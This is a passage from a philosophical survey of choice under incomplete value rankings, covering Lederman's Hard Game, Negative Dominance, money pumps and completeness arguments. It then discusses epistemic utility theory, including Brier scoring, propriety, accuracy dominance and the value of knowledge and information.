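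Francis and Gustafsson also give a more formal argument. Suppose we swap the outcomes of the plain gamble, so that it yields B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than the swapped one however the coin lands. If the swap doesn't change the value of the plain gamble, the sweetened gamble is also better than the plain one. An opponent could say that swaps do matter when the outcomes are unranked, so they start with easier swaps. They assume that swapping two equally likely outcomes makes no difference when one is at least as good as the other in every respect. This covers swapping either A or B with a bleak future that has less of both goods.

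| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Bleak |
| 2 | Bleak | B | A |
| 3 | B | Bleak | A |
| 4 | B | A | Bleak |

Each gamble here comes from the one above it by an easy swap. Under the sure-thing principle, the planner should ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so she should be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4, which differ only because A and B have changed places in States 1 and 2. Ignoring State 3, she should therefore be indifferent to swapping A and B. To resist this conclusion, a defender of Statewise Maximality has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the easy swaps.

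In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) objects that Statewise Maximality goes wrong even when each gamble involves only one good. His example is Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons. She can't decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, nor whether to trade two matchsticks for four marbles. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick, and she is neutral about risk. In one coin toss, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The matchstick toss is worth nothing on average and the marble toss is worth one marble, so she should prefer the marble toss. Statewise Maximality permits her not to, because she can't rank the two tosses' outcomes on either heads or tails. On heads, the marble toss leaves her with two fewer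 marbles and four more matchsticks than the matchstick toss would. On tails, it leaves her with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks.

Hare described and then rejected a theory called deferentialism, which would justify Statewise Maximality by letting people weigh goods differently in different states. Lederman points out that Mira could then refuse a coin toss that would win her 100 matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails, by giving matchsticks almost no weight on heads and almost full weight on tails.

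### Negative Dominance and Independence

Accepting Stochastic Dominance does not solve Lederman's main puzzle, which concerns a game he calls the Hard Game. If a fair coin lands heads, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. If it lands tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which she would gladly accept as a gift, so it seems she should play.

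But neither prize is better than what she already has. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives the name Negative Dominance to the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. If this is right, the Hard Game is not better than her present holdings. Lederman notes that when the ranking is complete, the principle reduces to the very weak requirement that one gamble is at least as good as another if every outcome of the first is at least as good as every outcome of the second.

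It would also be odd to require Mira to give up her present holdings for a coin toss between the two trades, because she may choose her holdings or either trade when all three are offered directly.

The reasoning about averages ignores the fact that Mira gains one good only by losing the other, so one might blame it for the verdict. Lederman therefore derives the same verdict from the weaker claim that a gamble whose prizes differ in only one good is exactly as good for Mira as its average. The derivation also uses a four-sided die and Independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about mixing gambles.

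| Roll | Original game | Improved game | Average of each pair of rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks, −2 marbles |
| 2 | −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −2 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles | −2 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles | −2 matchsticks, +4 marbles |

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good for Mira as what she has. So is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
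2. By Independence, an even chance of playing either of these games is also exactly as good as what she has. The original die game gives the same chances of the same prizes.
3. The improved game adds four matchsticks to roll 2 and four marbles to roll 4, so it is better than what she has.
4. In the improved game, rolls 1 and 2 both yield four matchsticks and differ only in marbles, while rolls 3 and 4 both yield four marbles and differ only in matchsticks. Independence allows us to replace each pair with its average, and the result is the Hard Game.

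The Hard Game is therefore better than what Mira has, which contradicts Negative Dominance. The conflict requires two outcomes that she can't rank against what she has, but whose average is better. Lederman shows that it can arise even if she doesn't value the goods in exact proportion to their number.

The same can happen with whole futures. Suppose Future M has welfare 79 and knowledge 49. If *k* can take any value from 1/4 to 2/5, neither A nor B is better than M. But an even chance of A or B has an average welfare of 80 and an average knowledge of 50, both higher than M's.

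Multi-utility representations satisfy Independence, so anyone who uses one for this kind of ranking has to give up Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson are willing to do so. They imagine a choice between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and an even chance of one that pays $100,000 with 55 days or one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both pay and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the certain job, even if she couldn't rank it against either of the gamble's possible outcomes. They think Negative Dominance gives too much weight to overall rankings and neglects the considerations behind them.

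Lederman is less comfortable with this, because if Mira must play, her reason can't be that one of the prizes is better than what she has. He finds a requirement to play easier to accept if "better" is complete but vague, as Broome and Dorr and colleagues believe. However we weigh the two goods, at least one of the prizes is then better than what Mira has, because together they add two of each. So it could be definite that the Hard Game is better without being definite which prize makes it better.

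The alternative is to give up Independence. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and a rule that a gamble is exactly as good as its average whenever all its prizes can be ranked against one another. Under a theory that combines all three, Mira should accept an even chance of gaining four of each good or losing two of each, but she needn't play the Hard Game, which has the same average. Lederman still wants an explanation of why Independence would fail here. Philosophers who reject it to make room for risk aversion usually permit risk aversion without requiring it, and Mira is neutral about risk.

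We could also avoid the puzzle by insisting on completeness. Lederman counts the puzzle as some, but not strong, evidence for completeness. The value of a bundle of dollar bills is easy to determine even though people dispute the value of casino gambles. Similarly, betterness among gambles could be disorderly without casting doubt on a theory of betterness among outcomes.

### A dominance argument for completeness

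In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue more forcefully for completeness. They replace the claim about averages with a weak principle about what is good for people. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that slightly improving the artist's life doesn't change this. Two lotteries depend on the same fair coin.

| Lottery | Person | Heads | Tails |
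|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person 1 | Artist | Banker |
| 1 | Person 2 | Banker | Artist |
| 2 | Person 1 | Improved artist | Banker |
| 2 | Person 2 | Artist | Banker |

A principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good applies when each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. Under this principle, a lottery is better overall if its prospects, judged by stochastic dominance, are at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Lottery 2 gives Person 1 better prospects than Lottery 1 does and gives Person 2 the same prospects, so Lottery 2 is better overall.

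But in Lottery 2 the two people end up with the same kind of life, and in Lottery 1 they end up with different kinds. If the lives are incomparable, neither outcome of Lottery 2 seems better than either outcome of Lottery 1. Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts both principles should deny that the lives are incomparable. The proof also needs three auxiliary assumptions:

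- **Richness.** The ranking covers every assignment of lives to finitely many people, and every lottery over finitely many such outcomes.
- **Incomparability Transmission.** If two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, the outcomes are incomparable too.
- **Small Improvements.** If an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make someone's life in it slightly better, or slightly worse, without making it comparable with either of them.

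The argument would survive some exceptions to these assumptions, because it needs only one case with the structure of the example.

Tarsney and colleagues use similar examples against other kinds of incompleteness. If we replace the banker's life with non-existence, the argument counts against views on which adding a person to the population can make an outcome incomparable with the original. If we replace individuals with groups, it counts against the view that sufficiently sharp trade-offs, for instance between total welfare and equality, always make outcomes incomparable. With further assumptions, including Stochastic Dominance and transitivity, they extend completeness from outcomes to lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

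In their framework, an outcome consists only of who exists and how their lives go. The argument applies to A and B if Future B's knowledge counts only because it improves people's lives, but Personal Good doesn't cover any value that knowledge has apart from anyone's life. Lederman notes that the idea that each person's prospects matter doesn't carry over to abstract dimensions of value, because a dimension has no interests.

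Someone who wants to keep incomparability could reject Personal Good, as Bader told Tarsney and colleagues he would. Egalitarians may already reject it because it can favour gambles that are certain to leave people unequal. But this concern has no special connection with incompleteness, and in the example Personal Good favours Lottery 2, the lottery whose outcomes are equal.

Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural to give up Negative Dominance, and they offer a weaker replacement. It says that one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 passes this test. If a completion ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, the heads outcome of Lottery 2 is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1. If it ranks the banker's life higher, the tails outcome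 of Lottery 2 is better than both. Schoenfield can't adopt this solution, because her principle implies Negative Dominance.

The two principles can also conflict when all outcomes can be ranked, if a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a process creates groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 people and so on, with a one-in-three chance of stopping after each group. Everyone in the last group has welfare of −1, and everyone else has welfare of 1. Each person who exists has a two-in-three chance of a good life. But the last group always outnumbers all the earlier groups combined by one, so total welfare is certain to be −1. If we reverse the signs, each person has only a one-in-three chance of a good life, yet total welfare is certain to be 1. Personal Good implies that the original lottery is better, while Negative Dominance, combined with total utilitarianism, implies that it is not. At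 least one of the principles therefore has exceptions, which weakens any argument that relies on both.

### Money pumps

A money-pump argument is meant to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational because it can leave someone worse off after a series of acceptable trades. Suppose the planner has A+ and can swap it for B. Neither is better, so she may accept. She may then swap B for A for the same reason, but A is worse than the A+ she started with. The trades could continue with slightly worse versions of B and A, and she would lose a point of welfare each round.

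Someone with circular preferences is in a worse position than the planner, because she prefers each option to the one she gives up for it. The planner prefers neither B to A+ nor A to B, so nothing requires her to trade, and we can't predict that she will. Gustafsson has defended a money-pump argument for completeness, but he and Francis acknowledge that such arguments need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

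The planner can avoid the loss by remembering her past choices and refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up or turned down. After trading A+ for B, she would refuse A. She could still choose freely between A+ and B at the start.

Under this rule, a planner's history affects what she may choose. A planner who has always had B may swap it for A, while one who gave up A+ to get B may not, although both face the same options and rank futures in the same way. A supporter of the money-pump argument can object that only the options still available should matter, but that is a further assumption. It is hard to see why a planner who can foresee a pointless loss should not take her past choices into account to avoid it.

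Another worry is that the rule makes her preferences complete in practice. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that its proposal for protecting such agents "just frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is the process by which an agent's choices come to resemble those of someone with a complete ranking. A planner who trades A+ for B and then refuses A acts like someone who ranks B above A. But if she had traded B+ for A and then refused B, she would have acted like someone who ranks A above B. A complete ranking could explain either sequence, but no single ranking could explain both.

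### Deciding without a single number

The most permissive way to choose without one number is to allow any undominated option, meaning any option with no better alternative. Under this rule, if the planner's options are A, B and M, she may choose any of the three.

Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if it is best according to at least one acceptable value function. This rule excludes M because, for every *k*, M scores lower than the average of A's and B's scores, so at least one of them scores higher than M. Lederman finds this implausible when M is permissible in a choice against A alone and in a choice against B alone. But if the planner can also toss a coin between A and B and accepts Independence, the toss is better than M, so even the permissive rule excludes M. If she accepts Negative Dominance instead, she may still choose M.

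Sometimes the planner can avoid the problem by describing her options in more detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Each seems able to gain only what the other loses, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

They apply the same idea to one person with two values. Suppose a policy leading to Future B could be carried out in two ways, which the planner currently treats as equally likely. The table shows two things she might discover if she looked more closely. In both cases, welfare still averages 70 and knowledge 80, as in B.

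| What she discovers | One version of B (welfare, knowledge) | Other version of B (welfare, knowledge) | Compared with A (90, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conflict remains | 75, 90 | 65, 70 | Each has more knowledge and less welfare |
| The conflict disappears | 92, 85 | 48, 75 | The first has more of both |

If the conflict disappears, she can choose the version with welfare 92 and knowledge 85 without deciding how much knowledge matters. London and Mohseni prove that refining an option has a positive probability of revealing one that is at least as good as every alternative on both values and better on at least one. The theorem assumes that she isn't certain in advance that no such option exists.

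London and Mohseni assume that a decision-maker's current valuation of an option already equals what she expects its value to be after refinement, so the method doesn't require her to be optimistic about the policy. She gains because she can pick the better version instead of accepting the average. The method therefore works only if she can control which version comes about.

London and Mohseni also show that, for someone with a single utility function, refinement has positive expected value when it is free and might reveal a difference between the versions. If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains steadily shrink, she should stop once the next expected gain is smaller than the cost. A planner who can't weigh welfare against knowledge may have no single measure of that gain, so she would need another way to decide when to stop.

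## Scoring the accuracy of a person's beliefs and confidence

Nothing so far explains how anyone could arrive at a knowledge score like Future B's 80. Philosophers have a well-developed measure of something narrower, the accuracy of one person's beliefs and confidence. It comes from epistemic utility theory, which applies decision theory to credences instead of actions.

In ordinary decision theory, a utility function gives a number to each combination of an act and a state of the world, such as taking an umbrella when it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that an epistemic utility function gives a number to each combination of a set of credences and a state of the world. The number measures how good those credences are epistemically, ignoring any comfort or profit they bring. Many who use the theory think accuracy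 is the only fundamental epistemic good, so they treat accuracy as a utilitarian treats welfare. The ideal is to have credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood.

### The Brier penalty

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts, and philosophers now use it to score credences. The Brier penalty is the square of the difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

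| Credence | Penalty if the proposition is true | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Suppose someone has credence *p* in a proposition and wonders how accurate a credence of *x* would be. By her own lights, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *x*, and the squared term before it is zero only when *x* equals *p*. She therefore expects the smallest penalty from the credence she already has, which makes the Brier penalty a strictly proper scoring rule. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce describes how an employer could use such a rule to dock a forecaster's pay by the size of her penalty. A forecaster who thought the chance of rain was 60 per cent would then lose least, on average, by announcing 60 per cent. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007)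 says that proper rules "encourage candor".

It may seem simpler to use the plain distance between credence and truth value, without squaring it. The expected penalty is then

*p*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*x*.

If a credence is penalized by its distance from the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), a person whose credence is above one half minimizes her expected penalty by becoming certain. With a credence of 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.48 if she keeps it and 0.4 if she becomes certain. In Joyce's example, a person thinks a die is fair and has credence 5/6, for each face, that it won't come up. Her distances add up to about 1.67 however the die lands. If she were certain of all six claims, the total would be only 1, even though she knows that one of them must be false. The Brier penalty, which squares each distance, favors her actual credences, with a total of about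 0.83 compared with 1 for certainty.

Another natural measure is the straight-line distance between a person's credences and the truth values, which is the square root of her total Brier penalty. The two measures rank sets of credences identically in any one state of the world, but the distance isn't proper. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) considers someone with credence 0.9 in a proposition and 0.1 in its negation. By her current credences, her expected distance is about 0.25, but it would be only about 0.14 if she became certain of the proposition. So whether a measure is proper depends on more than how it ranks credences in each state. Similarly, squaring the scores of the three futures earlier kept their order but changed which gamble had the higher average.

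### When more confidence is an improvement

A person with credence *p* in a claim expects a Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at a credence of 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.9. So the more confident she is, the more accurate she expects to be, but her actual accuracy may differ. Suppose she has the same credence in each of a hundred claims, and 60 of them are true. Her average penalty is 0.24 if that credence is 0.6 and 0.33 if it is 0.9. At 0.9 she does worse than if she had a credence of 0.5 in every claim, which has a penalty of 0.25 whatever the facts are.

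If 90 of the claims had been true, the average penalty would have been 0.09 for the credence of 0.9 and 0.18 for the credence of 0.6. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by 0.15 for each true claim and increases it by 0.45 for each false one, so the extra confidence improves the score only if more than three quarters of the claims are true. Anyone who valued confidence for its own sake would have to say that the extra confidence helped in both cases.

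### Why accuracy measures should be proper

Joyce, adapting an argument from Allan Gibbard, thinks improper measures require people with reasonable credences to regard other credences as more accurate than their own. The person with the fair die would be in this position if accuracy were plain distance. Joyce compares her to someone who says "it's raining, but I don't believe it". Since her credences about the die are clearly rational, he concludes that the measure is at fault.

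How far this argument extends depends on which credences are clearly rational. Joyce has also argued that any credences that obey the laws of probability could be the right response to some evidence, because someone might learn that those credences match the objective chances. Alan Hájek doubts this, because some claims, such as ethical and mathematical ones, may not have objective chances.

Levinstein finds it hard to derive propriety from accuracy alone. Accuracy is supposed to be closeness to the truth, and two of the most common measures of closeness are plain distance and straight-line distance.

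### Accuracy dominance

Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability, so a person's credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. The traditional defence, the Dutch book argument, is that anyone who breaks these laws is open to a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Critics answered that losing money has nothing to do with how well beliefs represent the world. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) instead defends probabilism by appealing to the accuracy of credences.

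His example is a person with credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. The proposition here is that it will rain.

| Credence in rain, in no rain | Average Brier penalty if it rains | Average Brier penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The second pair is more accurate whether or not it rains. If we plot each pair as a point, the pairs that add up to 1 lie on a straight line between (1, 0), which is perfectly accurate if it rains, and (0, 1), which is perfectly accurate if it doesn't. The nearest point on this line to (0.6, 0.2) is (0.7, 0.3), and the step between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either end of the line is therefore smaller from (0.7, 0.3) than from (0.6, 0.2), by the square of the length of that step.

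Under any continuous and strictly proper measure of accuracy, if a person's credences break the laws of probability, some credences that obey them are more accurate in every state of the world. If her credences obey the laws, no alternative is at least as accurate in every state and more accurate in some. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* covers measures that add up penalties across propositions, and Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, extends the theorem to measures that don't. Probabilism follows if it is irrational to hold credences when others that obey the laws are more accurate in every state.

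This is a weak requirement. Someone with credence 0.99 that the Earth is flat and 0.01 that it isn't satisfies it, because she would be very accurate if the Earth were flat. The argument may also need a single measure of accuracy. Aaron Bronfman pointed out that the credences that beat a given incoherent set on one measure may not beat it on another. For every alternative, an incoherent person might find an acceptable measure on which it does worse than her own credences in some state. Richard Pettigrew agrees that the argument loses force unless we choose one measure, though Levinstein doubts that the objection succeeds.

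### Averaging over practical decisions

Levinstein chooses a measure by assuming that all value is ultimately practical. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. With the umbrella, she loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. Without it, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If her credence in rain is *x*, her expected loss is 2 − *x* with the umbrella and 4*x* without it, so she should take it when *x* is above 2/5.

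Since she loses at least 1 unit if it rains whatever she does, she loses 3 more units by choosing wrongly if it rains, and 2 if it stays dry. Dividing each extra loss by their sum gives 3/5 and 2/5. Any choice between two acts that depends on a single proposition has the same form once we rescale it. A person acts as if the proposition is true when her credence in it is above a threshold *q*. She loses 1 − *q* if it is true and she doesn't act as if it is, and *q* if it is false and she acts as if it is true.

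For the umbrella alone, a credence of 0.41 is as good as one of 0.99, because both lead Alice to take it. But she doesn't know which decisions she will face. Suppose every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the stakes are always the same. If the proposition is true, a credence of *x* leads her to choose wrongly at every threshold above *x*. If it is false, she chooses wrongly at every threshold below *x*. Her average losses are

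∫ (1 − *q*) d*q* from *x* to 1 = (1 − *x*)²/2 if it is true, and

∫ *q* d*q* from 0 to *x* = *x*²/2 if it is false.

These are half the Brier penalties. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that averaging losses in this way gives a proper scoring rule however we weight the thresholds. At each threshold, Alice's credence selects the act that she expects to have the lower loss, so she can't expect any other credence to do better on average. The rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* adds that every continuous, strictly proper rule comes from some way of weighting the thresholds.

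Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 can produce the logarithmic penalty. This penalty is minus the natural logarithm of a person's credence in whichever of the proposition and its negation is true. It suits decisions about unlikely disasters. For example, a homeowner with credence 0.01 that her house will burn down should pay far more for insurance than one with credence 0.0001. Levinstein notes that the fit isn't perfect, because whether a credence is one in a million or one in ten million makes almost no practical difference.

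The choice of scoring rule can affect which evidence is more worth having. Alice has credence 0.5 that her baseball team will win tonight. She could find out who is pitching, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she could take a 20 per cent chance of learning the result for certain. Finding out who is pitching gives her the lower expected Brier penalty (0.1875 against 0.2), but taking the chance gives her the lower expected logarithmic penalty (about 0.55 against 0.56). Other comparisons come out the same on every proper rule. In Levinstein's example, an election poll of 5,000 people is better than an equally well-conducted poll of 50. Someone who accepted all the proper rules could use them like a multi-utility representation, ranking the larger poll above the smaller one and leaving Alice's two options unranked.

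### Whether epistemic value is independent

Levinstein describes epistemic value as "quasi-separable" from practical value. We can score a person's credence without mentioning any particular decision, but the scoring rule depends on the decisions she expects to face and how much is at stake in them, so her credence about rain counts for more than her credence that the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. If accuracy were valuable only because it leads to better decisions, adding it to a future's welfare as a separate good would count those benefits twice.

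Gabrielle Kerbel, building on an idea of Sophie Horowitz's, derives a scoring rule from guesses instead of payoffs. A person must guess either that a proposition is true or that a coin with a known bias will land heads, and she scores 1 for a correct guess. Averaged equally over all biases, her expected score is an amount that doesn't depend on her credence, minus half the Brier penalty. Nothing practical depends on these guesses, so the fact that the Brier penalty also measures average practical loss, as Schervish's theorem shows, is no evidence that accuracy has only practical value. Levinstein's derivation also sets aside any value people place directly on their beliefs, and he accepts that a purely epistemic defence of proper rules may succeed.

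Hilary Greaves uses an imaginary garden to illustrate a problem with treating accuracy as a good to promote, as utilitarians treat welfare. Emily can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out to play. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten will come out.

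If she believes her eyes, her best option is credence 0.5 about each of the ten, for a total Brier penalty of 2.5. If she could convince herself that the child isn't there, her penalty would be 1 for that mistake and 0 for the other ten. Greaves takes such cases to show that epistemic rationality isn't a matter of promoting accuracy. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that we should judge acts by what they cause and beliefs by how well they fit the world. Deceiving herself is the act that best promotes accuracy, but the resulting state of mind is irrational, because she would know that a credence of 1 in the child's presence fits the world better.

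If this reply is right, a person can be less rational yet more accurate overall. That is a difficulty for a theory of rational belief, but not for someone who only wants to rank outcomes by how accurate people are.

### Whether inaccuracy is a quantity

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, object that nobody has shown that inaccuracy is a numerical quantity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets us measure practical utility numerically only if a person's preferences satisfy its axioms. The usual defences of those axioms appeal to what people choose and what they stand to lose. Epistemic utility theorists can't use these defences because they want a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

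The small-improvement argument against completeness can also be applied to accuracy. Alison has credence 0.4 in a truth of mechanics and 0.6 in a truth of genetics, and Bill has the reverse. Neither seems more accurate overall. Carole has 0.4 and 0.61, so she is more accurate than Alison, but she doesn't seem more accurate than Bill. If we add up Brier penalties, Alison and Bill each have a total of 0.52, and Carole's is lower. But adding the penalties with equal weights treats mechanics and genetics as equally important, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no purely epistemic reason for that or any other weighting.

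Independence raises a different difficulty, because it is unclear what a gamble between sets of credences would be. One candidate is a weighted average of the credences. Suppose two propositions are true. Alison now has credences of 3/4 and 1/4 in them, for a total Brier penalty of 0.625. Bill has 1/4 and 1/2, for a penalty of 0.8125, and Carole has 1 and 0. Blending one part of Alison's credences with 24 parts of Carole's gives a penalty of about 0.98, while the same blend of Bill's and Carole's gives about 0.96. Alison's credences score better than Bill's before blending but worse after it, which violates independence.

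A defender can reply that a blend isn't a gamble. A coin toss between being certain of a proposition and being certain of its negation leaves a person certain either way, while the blend leaves her undecided. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider real gambles over what a person believes and what the world is like. They answer that nobody has explained what makes one such gamble objectively more accurate than another without assuming that we can average inaccuracy, which is the claim in dispute.

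Joyce calls precise measurement a "useful fiction". His earlier defence was that accuracy may be a vague concept, in which case we can rely on whatever is true on every way of making it precise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that some ways of making it precise may not use real numbers. Another defence starts from work on measuring belief. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* describes approaches that explain the numbers through relations among belief states, without appealing to choices. These approaches could justify numerical credences, but a numerical measure of inaccuracy would need a further argument.

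The dominance argument still involves a trade-off, even though it only requires one set of credences to be more accurate than another in each state, not more accurate by some amount. Suppose someone's credences in rain and no rain move from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3). If it rains, the first credence is now closer to the truth by 0.1 and the second is further away by 0.1, so the two pairs are equally accurate when measured by plain distance. The main reason for rejecting plain distance is that it isn't proper, and propriety is defined by averages.

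Levinstein's approach supplies a quantity because it begins with a person's utilities and averages her losses. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also think that only practical foundations are sound. The drawback is that two people with the same credences can have different scores because they expect to face different decisions.

### What accuracy leaves out

A person could be very accurate about how many blades of grass are on her lawn and have no idea what the laws of physics are. We can give more weight to important propositions, and the measure stays strictly proper as long as the weights are fixed. In later work, Levinstein objects that a proposition's importance sometimes depends on how things turn out. For example, someone's beliefs about another person's wellbeing matter a great deal if the two meet and she falls in love, but much less if they never meet. Once the weights vary with the outcome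 in this way, the measure is no longer strictly proper, and the dominance argument fails.

Graham Oddie argues that accuracy measures also ignore how close a false belief is to the truth. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose one person is certain that it has two, and another divides her credence equally between two and three. Oddie thinks the first person is closer to the truth, because two is closer to one than three is. But the first person's total Brier penalty is 2, and the second person's is only 1.5.

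Outright beliefs, which a person either holds or doesn't, raise a more basic tension between William James's two commandments, to believe truth and to avoid error. Someone who believes nothing avoids all error but believes no truths. If a true belief has value *R* and a false one has value −*W*, believing a proposition has positive expected value when a person's credence in it is above *W*/(*R* + *W*). A person with a credence of 0.65 should believe it if *R* is 2 and *W* is 3, but not if *R* is 1 and *W* is 2.

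Isaac Levi made information a separate goal in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). On his approach, the value of accepting an answer is a weighted average of its truth and its information, and an answer has more information when it rules out more possibilities. Suppose a disease has three possible causes, with credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and ruling out each cause gives a third of the total information. The table shows the expected value of three answers for different weights on truth.

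| Answer | Weight on truth 0.6 | Weight on truth 0.7 | Weight on truth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the first cause | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| It is the first or second | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| It is one of the three | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The last answer is certain to be true but rules nothing out, and it is best only when truth has most of the weight. We have to set this weight, like *k*, by judging how much each good matters. In Levi's theory, the trade-off arises even before anyone compares knowledge with welfare.

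Joyce leaves open whether a measure for credences should take into account how informative a proposition is. Some philosophers think that being confident of a specific truth is a greater achievement than being equally confident of a vague one. Others reply that confidence in the specific truth is only harder to justify, and that this difficulty has nothing to do with accuracy.

The score also doesn't measure justification. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a truth because of a horoscope gets a lower penalty than someone who is 80 per cent sure of it after studying the evidence. Those who think accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic good reply that evidence matters because following it is the rational way to pursue accuracy. They try to derive the rules for responding to evidence, one at a time, from the goal of accuracy. Christopher Meacham objects that these derivations use different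 decision principles, which may be incompatible.

Understanding is even harder to include in a score. A student might have high credence in every sentence of a physics textbook without seeing how any of them explains another. Scoring her credences about what explains what would help, but she could have memorised those claims too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* says it is natural to rank understanding above knowledge and true belief, though philosophers disagree about whether it is more valuable and, if so, why.

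### Knowledge and true belief

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that someone with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as someone who knows the way. Philosophers have debated ever since why knowledge should be better than true belief. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, Steve believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because he likes their uniforms, and Yolanda believes it because she knows their statistics. Both are right, and they would do equally well betting on the team. If they are equally confident, they also get the same Brier penalty, even though most people would rather be in Yolanda's position.

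Socrates suggested that knowledge is more stable than mere true belief, because a person who can explain why something is true is less likely to forget it or be talked out of it. If stability were the only difference, a measure of accuracy could include it by scoring people's credences over time. But dogmatists can hold unsupported beliefs more firmly than other people hold what they know. Timothy Williamson replies that knowledge is more stable in people whose minds are working properly. However, a healthy mind may also form firm beliefs on poor evidence, such as the belief that a sudden noise is a predator, because such beliefs help us survive.

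Virtue epistemologists such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco say that knowledge is success through ability. On this view, an archer deserves credit for hitting a target through skill but not for hitting it by luck, and Yolanda deserves similar credit for being right. Critics doubt that all knowledge is an achievement, since some knowledge takes very little effort. If credit explains why Yolanda's position is better than Steve's, no function of credences and truth values alone can measure the difference, because theirs are the same.

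## How knowledge can count in the value of a future

Even with a perfect measure of knowledge, we would not know how much better Future B's score of 80 makes it. Some philosophers value knowledge only because it helps people get other things. Others count it as part of what makes a life go well, or as good in itself even if it benefits no one. Still others doubt that epistemic and practical standards ever combine into one verdict.

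### Knowledge as a means

Suppose someone can take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise, or decline it and get nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 60 − 40, or 20, so she should take it. Now suppose a perfect test would reveal beforehand whether she would win. She would gamble only if the result was good, so she would have a 0.6 chance of gaining 100 and would otherwise lose nothing. The test raises her expected value from 20 to 60, so she should be willing to pay up to 40 for it.

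In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931, as had Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note. If *P*(*e*) is the probability of result *e*, and *V*(*a* | *e*) is the expected value of option *a* given that result, the theorem rests on the inequality

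max over *a* of Σ *P*(*e*)*V*(*a* | *e*) ≤ Σ *P*(*e*) × max over *a* of *V*(*a* | *e*).

The left side is the value of choosing now, which means picking the same option whatever the result would be. The right side is the value of waiting, which allows a different option for each result. The two sides are equal when no result would change the choice. If the test were right only 55 per cent of the time, she would gamble even after a bad result, so the test would be worth nothing to her. A test that was right 80 per cent of the time would raise her expected value to 40.

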